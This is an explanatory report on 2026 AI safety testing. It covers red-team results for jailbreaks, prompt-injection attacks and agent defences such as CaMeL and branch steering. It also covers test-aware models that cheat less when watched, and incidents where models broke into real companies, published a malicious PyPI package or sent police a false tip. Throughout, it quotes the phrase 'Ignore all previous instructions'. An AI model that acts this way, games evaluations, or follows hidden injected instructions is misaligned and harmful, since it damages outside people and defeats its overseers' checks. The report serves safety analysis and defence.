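Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. To test Fable's cyber safeguards, it had another AI model imitate a human attacker with goals such as encrypting a victim's files. The attacking model could send up to 400 requests. It was notified whenever the safeguards blocked it, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A program then checked whether the attack had worked. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as its predecessor, Fable 5.

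Anthropic also hired outside firms. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. Each task required an exploit, a working attack on a known software flaw. The testers got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They also found no universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for most or all tasks.

The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that one was a repair of the flaw, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that each looked harmless, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Four of these ended in a working exploit, and in all four a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

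Anthropic says in the card that it expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. If so, the four exploits matter little. But this is only an expectation, and Anthropic could have tested it by giving the weaker model the same tasks alone.

Two other firms found less. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 "dual-use" ones, whose answers could serve attack or defence. The attacker got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

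The card's account of these tests lists no resulting fixes. But Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking than its predecessor, so the classifiers also block some harmless requests.

| Claim in the card | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs but allows them in source code | Yes, any customer can try |
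| Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests | Only with the firm's records |
| Its testers got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone | Partly: the flaws are public and the model is on sale, but the card names only one of the flaws |
| Ten of the 11 possible breaks used only requests that Anthropic permits | Only with the transcripts |
| Gray Swan's attacker got useful answers to 2 of 200 questions | Only with Gray Swan's questions and records |
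| Fable 5.1 is about as robust as Fable 5 against Anthropic's automated attacker | Only with access to Anthropic's test system |
| Anthropic has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak | An outsider could produce a counterexample but could not confirm that none exists |

The last claim depends on Anthropic's own scale, which rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is severe in all four respects. A universal jailbreak that only experts could discover might therefore get a lower rating.

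### What 3,000 failed attacks can prove

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 harmful requests and the safeguards stop every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit.

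If 10 million requests a day were all harmful, a failure rate of 0.1% would allow 10,000 failures daily. If only one in 1,000 were harmful, it would allow 10. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in 10 million, the testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

Smaller tests provide weaker evidence of safety. Gray Swan's attacker failed on all 100 harmful questions, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%. It succeeded on two of 100 dual-use questions, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 6%.

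All these limits assume that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive in use. This is reasonable for ordinary customers who stumble on a failure, but not for an attacker, who learns from each refusal.

A jailbreak that random testing would almost never find may work nearly every time once somebody has found it. A combination lock with four dials is similar. It has 10,000 combinations, and a tester who tries 3,000 of them at random and fails has some evidence that guessing is slow. But if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief who listens needs at most 40 tries, and can then write the combination down and give it to others.

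Tests of Fable 5 show how much results can differ when testers try to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 9 June, reports that its cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%) at a standard set of hacking tasks. Nobody in that test was trying to get round the safeguards, but when red-teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did try, they had a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours.

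In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had mainly tested against attacks that did not adapt to the defence.

Simply repeating an attack can make it much more likely to succeed. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that hidden-instruction attacks succeeded about half the time within ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would have succeeded only about 6.7% of the time. A company could truthfully report that its model resisted 93% of attacks and leave out how many tries a real attacker would get.

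Companies also combine several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. If two independent filters each miss 1% of attacks and every request must pass both, only one attack in 10,000 gets through. Fable 5's cyber filter also has two stages, but only the first, a check that uses little compute, screens all traffic. The second is a model that examines only what the first has flagged. An attack gets through if either stage passes it, so two stages that each missed 1% would together miss about 2%. Using the second stage this way should reduce false alarms, and the model's own training to refuse adds another layer of protection. But an outsider who reads only that a product has two-stage protection could easily misjudge its strength.

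### How long safeguards take to break

Because a determined attacker will probably get through eventually, AISI also measures how long its experts take to break a system's safeguards. In December 2025, the British government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time to find a universal jailbreak had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. AISI still bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested.

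The increase is good evidence of progress. Many people who would spend ten minutes on a jailbreak would not spend a day on one, or would lack the skill to finish. A longer attack also gives the company more time to notice the user and block the account. The same institute does the testing, so a company's preferences are less likely to affect the results than the conclusions in the company's own card.

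In June 2026, AISI's first jailbreak for Fable 5 worked only on single questions. With about two more days of testing, its experts extended it to longer tasks in which the model uses tools. They could sometimes get the model to take several harmful steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a whole task. These times are not comparable with the earlier series. AISI said the effort did not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models, because it had worked in a compressed period and had to adapt its methods to longer tasks.

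The June card also reports that a public bug bounty had received about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on another model. Anthropic concluded that breaking Fable 5's safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI was still running its tests when the model came out.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real one. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that users lost access to both models on 12 June, three days after the card's date, following a US export-control directive. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), a jailbreak technique had prompted the controls. The models returned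 around the start of July with a new classifier that blocked this technique in more than 99% of cases.

The new figure is useful, but it covers one known technique. If the safeguards blocked exactly 99% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, a user would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries, unless Anthropic noticed first. The card included AISI's partial success, so it had not concealed the danger. But a reader who relied on the words "extremely difficult" would have been surprised by how soon the safeguards needed repair.

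Bengio and colleagues cite some evidence that safeguards are becoming cheaper to bypass relative to the cost of building and maintaining them. Their main example, which concerns training data rather than jailbreaks, is that as few as 250 malicious documents can make a model misbehave when a particular phrase later appears in its input. For jailbreaks, automated attackers like Gray Swan's could reduce the human hours needed. The time human experts took to break safeguards in 2025 may therefore overstate how long the same safeguards would last today.

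### Models that suspect a test

Red-teamers who try to jailbreak a model send roughly what a real attacker would send, so it matters little if the model recognises the test. But companies also run alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves when nobody is trying to trick it, for example whether it cheats on a task or ignores a limit on what it may do. A model that recognises an alignment evaluation may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

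AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the worst case, a model that suspected a test this often would behave perfectly whenever it did. If it misbehaved in 10% of the remaining cases, testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of all trials. Of 3,000 trials without a failure, only 120 would show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in those conditions would be 2.5% rather than 0.1%.

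The real effect is probably smaller, because a model can suspect a test and carry on as usual, as Anthropic instructs Claude to do in its written principles. Anthropic also looks for signs of suspicion inside the model. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a second AI model then judges whether awareness of a test influenced a real choice. In one audit, the second model judged that it had in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on LessWrong, takes these figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card and objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

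*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that gave models a task they could complete by cheating, with and without an opening sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

If these numbers held generally, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would understate its cheating by a factor of about five, while the same test of Fable 5.1 would be nearly accurate. The newer model cheated less in both conditions, but a buyer who compared the two models with such a test would overestimate the improvement. The experimenter calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison used only one environment and the sentence that seemed most likely to reveal that it was a test.

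Other developers have the same problem. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

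Test awareness also makes improved results hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer Claude models less aggressive than Mythos 5 in simulated cyberattacks. The two organizations disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness that they are being tested.

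Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why the model attacked real people during one of AISI's own tests. In repeated simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

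Companies can supplement tests by monitoring models as they work. OpenAI does this during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. These methods cover more realistic conditions than tests do, but they too may be getting less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

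### Is red-teaming theatre?

In "Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" (2024), Feffer and colleagues reviewed research and recent exercises by AI companies and found little agreement on what red-teaming meant. Exercises differed in what the testers attacked, what resources they had, and what the company did with the results. Their purposes also differed and were often vague. Feffer and colleagues accepted that red-teaming could be valuable, but argued that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close to security theatre.

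Cards have become much more specific since then, but parts of the criticism still apply. Anthropic released Fable 5 while AISI was still attacking its safeguards, so any later findings could not have affected the decision to launch. Companies can also get into the habit of reusing standard phrases. Three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, in almost the same words. Both statements may be true, but repeating a sentence for every model does little to help readers compare the models.

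The timing of tests is another weakness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. A model can cause serious harm earlier, while the company uses it internally. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester with access only to the finished model can't examine. Apollo Research sells testing and wants deeper access for firms like itself, but its point does not depend on who performs the tests.

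Red-teaming regularly finds real flaws, including two that a policy document would not have revealed. AISI jailbroke Fable 5, and an outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the sandbox incident as low in severity but published it.

Red-teaming can also become more consistent. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs gave Fable 5.1 the same tasks that Anthropic had reported for Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, which makes the results easier to compare. When Anthropic removed two tasks from its own automated test and added seven, it also ran the new version on the older models. For Fable 5, it chose tasks that weaker models could usually complete without safeguards, so that a failure would show that the safeguards had worked rather than that the task was too hard. Other companies could adopt these practices without agreeing on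 a single test. They could also share the four-part severity scale if someone other than the developer assigned the ratings.

However, if developers know a fixed set of tasks in advance, they can train safeguards to pass it, just as card scanners could be tuned to pass the council's approval tests. A good standard would therefore specify how testers work and report, but let them invent their own attacks.

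### What a red-team attestation should disclose

A signed statement that experts have red-teamed a model is worth little by itself. To judge one, a reader would need to know:

- which version of the model and its safeguards the testers attacked, and when
- which attackers the test was meant to imitate
- how many hours, attempts and people the testers had, what skills they brought, and whether they could see when the safeguards blocked them
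- what counted as a failure, and who decided doubtful cases
- how many failures the testers found, what the company changed, and whether they attacked again after the change
- how often the model suspected a test, and how its behaviour differed when it did
- which changes to the model or its safeguards would make the result out of date

The Fable 5.1 card covers some of these points well. It gives hours and requests for Trajectory Labs but only the number of prompts for 10a Labs, and it describes neither team's skills. It does explain how Anthropic judged the 11 possible breaks. Because Anthropic was judging its own product, a reviewer who read the transcripts could add a good deal of confidence.

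Safety test results can depend heavily on which version of a system is tested. In Anthropic's tests of single harmful requests, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time through the programming interface with no added instructions, and 99.53% of the time on Anthropic's own website, where standing instructions accompany each conversation. The failure rate was about 11 times higher through the programming interface. Neither test included all the safeguards that customers encounter, and Anthropic grades these tests strictly. But a company that published only the better number would mislead businesses that build their own products on the model.

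Companies can fairly object to full disclosure, because a detailed account of a successful jailbreak would teach others how to repeat it. They could publish the counts and conditions and show the transcripts only to a reviewer bound by confidentiality. They could also publish the details of a flaw after fixing it, as software makers often do.

An attestation would need frequent renewal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November, so tests of Fable 5.1 applied to the newest Fable model for only ten weeks.

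## Limiting AI agents by design: prompt injection and the 2026 test incidents

Red-teamers who jailbreak a model play a customer who wants to misuse it. But a stranger can also turn an AI agent against its customer by hiding instructions in the emails, web pages or files that the agent reads and acts on. Developers can train agents to ignore these instructions. They can also design agents so that this material cannot determine which actions they take.

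### An assistant reads a hostile email

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email, and a stranger has sent a message instructing the assistant to forward everything in the account to an outside address. A human secretary would know that this instruction didn't come from the boss, but a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's message as one run of text and may follow both.

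The programmer Simon Willison named this attack prompt injection, after SQL injection, because in both cases software joins trusted commands to untrusted text. Databases have had a reliable defence for decades in the parameterised query, which keeps the two separate. For language models, Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of its input while treating another part only as data.

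Developers have tried many partial remedies, such as training models to give the user's instructions priority, running filters that delete suspicious passages, marking the untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after it. All of these depend on a model behaving as it has learned to. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that training alone can never guarantee that a model will keep instructions separate from untrusted text, because the model has no internal record of where each word came from that an attacker can't forge.

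*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares these remedies to patching memory flaws in C programs. Patching has never caught up with attackers because user data and the program's own instructions sit in the same memory. Language models mix instructions and data in a similar way, and attacking them has taken little effort. According to the paper, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" worked against OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024.

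Training and filters can still make successful attacks much rarer. Willison objects that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", since an attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that work.

### CaMeL on one request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes an agent design called CaMeL. Willison explains it with the example of a user asking an agent to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

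CaMeL gives this sentence to a planning model that can't see the user's email. The planner writes a short program with three steps: fetch the last email, have a second model find Bob's address in it, and send the reminder to that address. Because the planner finishes the program before the email is fetched, nothing in the email can add a fourth step.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, then runs the program. It fetches the email, attaches labels recording its source and who may read it, and passes it to the second model, the reader, which has no tools. If the email contains an order to forward the whole inbox, the reader may follow it but can't forward anything, because the program accepts only an email address from the reader.

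An attacker could still make the reader return the wrong address by writing that Bob has moved to a new account and giving their own. The DeepMind researchers pointed out that an attacker could redirect messages this way in Willison's 2023 design, which had a planner and a reader but no labels. In CaMeL, the address inherits the email's label, and before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule that the recipient must be trustworthy. If the user's settings already approve the address, CaMeL sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user.

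The fixed program is the stronger of the two protections because it needs no list of approved people. But it assumes that the user's request is safe, and a user who pastes a stranger's text into the request exposes the planner to that text.

The labels protect the user only as well as the rules that go with them, and someone has to write and update those rules. Partly for this reason, the DeepMind researchers concede that prompt injection is "not fully solved". They also worry about user fatigue. A person who has to approve twenty harmless messages a day may approve the twenty-first without reading it, just as a careless second approver might approve access to model weights without checking the request.

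CaMeL also can't stop an attacker from lying. If the user asks only for a summary of an email that falsely claims a supplier has changed its bank account, the summary may repeat the claim. The agent has taken no forbidden action, but the user may pay the wrong account.

### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which one agent hands out work to others. They call their extension of the design to teams "Multi-CaMeL". The tasks involved email, banking, workplace chat and travel, and the researchers hid hostile instructions in the material the agents would read. They made 949 attempts with each model in each setting.

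| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which suggests that training has improved a lot. But the attacks came from a fixed set, and attackers who adapt do much better. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which red-teamers had some success against every leading model they attacked.

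About nine attacks succeeded against teams whose agents all used CaMeL, all by exploiting the same weakness. The researchers demonstrate it with three agents: a coordinator, one that reads a database, and one that sends messages. The user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on the chat service Slack. A hostile entry in the database contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

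The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treat this entry as data. The coordinator then asks the messaging agent to send Julie the summary, and pastes the summary into the request. The messaging agent's planner treats the whole request as coming from its user, so when it finds the outsider's instruction there, it adds an email to its plan.

Every agent in this team kept its own guarantee, so an auditor who examined them one at a time could have passed them all. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any team of at least two agents where one reads untrusted material, some request will carry that material into another agent's instructions. The proof assumes only that users can ask any agent to look something up and pass on what it found. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, as a parameterised query does, and its interpreter rejects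 any instruction that depends on data from a tool.

These protections make agents less useful. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered agents' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. The researchers turned off the rules about data for these tests, so the figures don't reflect the protection that approvals give or the trouble they cause.

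Most failures happened because the planner had to write the whole plan before it saw any data. An ordinary agent can fetch a second file if the first one shows that it's needed, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the plan already allowed for it. In several cases, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones instead, and the coordinator's fixed program continued anyway. Stronger models seem to work better under these constraints, so the loss in performance may keep shrinking.

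### Agents that use a screen

Planning ahead is much harder for an agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because a pop-up may appear or a button may have moved. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write a program that set out what to do in each situation that might arise. These programs had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with about 52 lines and 4 branches for simpler office tasks. About half of the steps in a plan were fallbacks that the agent did not use on a given run.

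With the defence, the agent achieved at most 57% of the performance of leading models without it. A task counted as solved if any of a set number of attempts succeeded, so results may be worse for someone who makes only one attempt. Some smaller models performed up to 19% better with the defence, perhaps because a detailed plan helps a weak model.

An attacker can't add steps to these plans but may be able to choose among the ones already there, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A typical plan includes an instruction to close a cookie notice if one appears. If an attacker places an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, the reader reports where it is, and the agent follows the steps the planner wrote, clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website.

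A rule can check the recipient's address in an email, but a click has no fixed meaning because the same click may close a notice or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues therefore expect any defence against branch steering to work only some of the time. They tried two defences, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, and designed attacks against both.

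*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes firmer limits. Each branch of the plan gets its own list of permitted websites and tools, which nothing on the screen can extend. This should stop the false cookie notice if the attacker's site is not on the list. If the plan needs a security-critical value that neither the user nor an approved source can supply, the agent asks the user, which brings back the problem of too many questions.

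### Products that use these ideas

Some of this research has reached products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers using the company's Agent Framework could turn on a system called FIDES. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the labels follow the content from one tool to the next.

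Microsoft illustrates the use of labels with an attack on coding assistants. A stranger posts a request in a company's public software project, asking the assistant to copy information from the company's private project into a comment. An assistant with access to both might comply. A rule that content labeled private can't go into a public comment would prevent this, however the stranger worded the request.

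FIDES gives up less flexibility than CaMeL. According to Foerster and colleagues, FIDES hides untrusted results from its planner, which chooses one action at a time, so the agent doesn't need a complete program at the start. Microsoft expects labels to reduce the need for human approval.

Google's Chrome browser uses a looser arrangement. Google acknowledges that the main planning model reads web pages and is therefore "inherently vulnerable" to injection. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the planner proposes. Google Cloud adds that the critic sees only a description of the action, and that the browser restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. The critic is harder to fool because it doesn't see the page, but it is still a model making a judgement, so it isn't guaranteed to stop every hijacked action. The looser design does let Chrome's agent change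 its plans when it finds something unexpected.

No design discussed here combines a firm guarantee with full flexibility. Willison quotes a 2025 paper on secure designs for agents, which says that its designs stop agents "from solving arbitrary tasks".

In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. They analyse eleven real attacks on agents and describe how established computer security principles could have prevented them. Finding the right principle is easier after an attack than before one. Still, a developer who followed this advice could replace the model without rebuilding the defences.

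### A boundary that existed only in the prompt

CaMeL assumes that the user is honest and that attacks come from a third party. In the summer of 2026, AI companies found that agents had also done serious harm while working on tasks the companies themselves had set.

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and published its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the tests, each of which required Claude to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and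 Irregular.

Claude Opus 4.7 was given a fictional target with the same name as a real company's web address. In four runs, the model broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it recognised that the system was real and carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package and published it on PyPI, the public library through which LiteLLM's customers had received malware in March. It needed an email address to open an account there, and tried to get money for a phone number before finding a free email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early on, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, but it then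 concluded that the internet was not real, partly because the date on the computers was in 2026.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

Anthropic had stated one boundary, that there was no internet access, but nobody had enforced it. The statement was also badly chosen, because it described the network, falsely, instead of telling the model what not to do. It gave the model a reason to believe that any website it could reach must be part of the exercise. The prompts didn't list which systems the model was allowed to attack.

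A simple test from inside the machines, such as trying to load a public website, would probably have revealed the mistake. Anthropic accepts that more careful checks beforehand, or live monitoring of the logs, could have revealed it sooner. The two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

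In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had believed the prompt, "arguably reasonably". By September, it had found a fourth incident, from January, and had changed its view. It now also blamed the models for biased reasoning, which led them to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and for recklessness in pursuing a task. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own account of them. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

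When the Mythos 5 run was replayed from chosen points with clues that made it plainer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it did not behave much better. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

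Williams-King and colleagues had drawn a related lesson from malware, which often checks whether it is running on an analyst's test machine and behaves well if it is. Mythos 5 presents the opposite problem, since it treated the idea that it was being tested as permission to attack. In both cases, the test result depends on how the software interprets its surroundings, whereas unplugging the network cable cuts off the connection regardless of that interpretation.

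Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. That is very likely right, because these models used an open connection and did not break out of anything. OpenAI's models, however, had escaped from a sealed environment through an unknown flaw in its software, so isolation is a design guarantee only while the software that provides it has no such flaw.

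### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company paused its cybersecurity tests and then set new conditions for itself and its partners. By default, a test should run in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved, since agents often look for workarounds when it can't.

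Prompts should now list the permitted targets and actions. They should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, though the model may disobey it.

These conditions would fit on a checklist, and an auditor could confirm most of them from records. But they require better evidence than many of the card industry's controls do. Checking that a machine can't reach the internet tests the isolation itself, whereas a signed isolation policy would show only that someone intended it.

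Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its monitors against the incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught this behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real.

Other changes concerned training. Anthropic suspected that models become reckless partly because they practise on tasks that reward cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its environment and attacked other companies' systems, while the publicly available models that Anthropic tested did nothing as severe. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month that spring and flagged more than 10% of the environments for various problems. Human reviewers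 had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

### Can anyone specify harm?

An agent that is meant to use the internet needs rules about what to do there. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic's rules, listed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), forbade it to buy anything, open or log in to an account, give personal details, or send anything destructive.

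An Anthropic model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent Philadelphia police an invented tip through an online form. Anthropic said the model's instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The police system had marked the tip as spam, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its monitoring.

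A rule against submitting any online form would have prevented the false tip, but it would also have blocked much useful work, such as booking a table. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues more generally that whether an action is appropriate often depends on context that fixed rules can't express. It recommends combining strict enforcement with policies that take account of context, so part of the system would again rely on judgement.

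The same difficulty stands in the way of a more ambitious idea, Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed in 2024. Such a system would have three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification or at least bounds the probability that it fails. Williams-King and colleagues, who also include Bengio, cite the proposal as one of several more principled approaches and argue that formal methods are essential where a failure could be catastrophic.

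Some dangers are easy to specify. A computer can check the rule "Never send private files to an address the user has not approved", but it can't check "Never send an email that hurts somebody", because the harm depends on who reads the email and what they do next. Supporters can reply that a partial specification is still worth having. For example, engineers could require an AI that controls a chemical plant to keep the pressure below a fixed limit, and they could prove that it does so without a complete theory of harm. This is a good answer for narrow systems, but it applies much less to a general assistant.

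A proof also applies to a real system only if its assumptions about the world are correct. If someone had tried to prove, before Anthropic's tests, that Claude could not reach the internet, they would probably have assumed that the network was set up as both companies understood it. Claude would have reached PyPI despite a valid proof, because that assumption was wrong.

Cost used to be another obstacle. Williams-King and colleagues cite an estimate of 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines in ordinary professional software. NASA spent about $30 million a year, or about $75 a line, to get a 400,000-line program down to 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines. At that rate the whole program has about 4 bugs, instead of 6,000 to 20,000.

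AI models now write very large proofs that a computer checks step by step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. Proofs like seL4's, which took specialists far longer to write than the kernel, could become practical for the software around an AI agent. CaMeL's interpreter would be a good candidate, because Peters-Gill and colleagues report that it can mislabel data. Suppose a program changes a setting only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the setting stays the same, and the interpreter may still label it trusted even though its value now depends on the email. A proof that the labels are always right would rule out this error.

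Even when proofs take less work, developers still have to choose which property to prove. Garby and colleagues, whose work Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss, define a stricter property than CaMeL's. Roughly, changing the untrusted text must not change the agent's visible behavior. That would rule out branch steering. But an assistant that fully satisfied this property could not give different answers to two different emails, so a developer who wants a useful agent has to prove a weaker property and decide how much strangers may influence what the agent does.

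## Outside audits under the 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised the US government that they would let outsiders check their safeguards. The accord followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies during tests. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026).

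### Four layers of control

The accord is two pages long. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the White House's first set of AI commitments in 2023, did not sign it.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company must put in place:

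- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release, and that ensure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work as intended and gets problems fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work as intended
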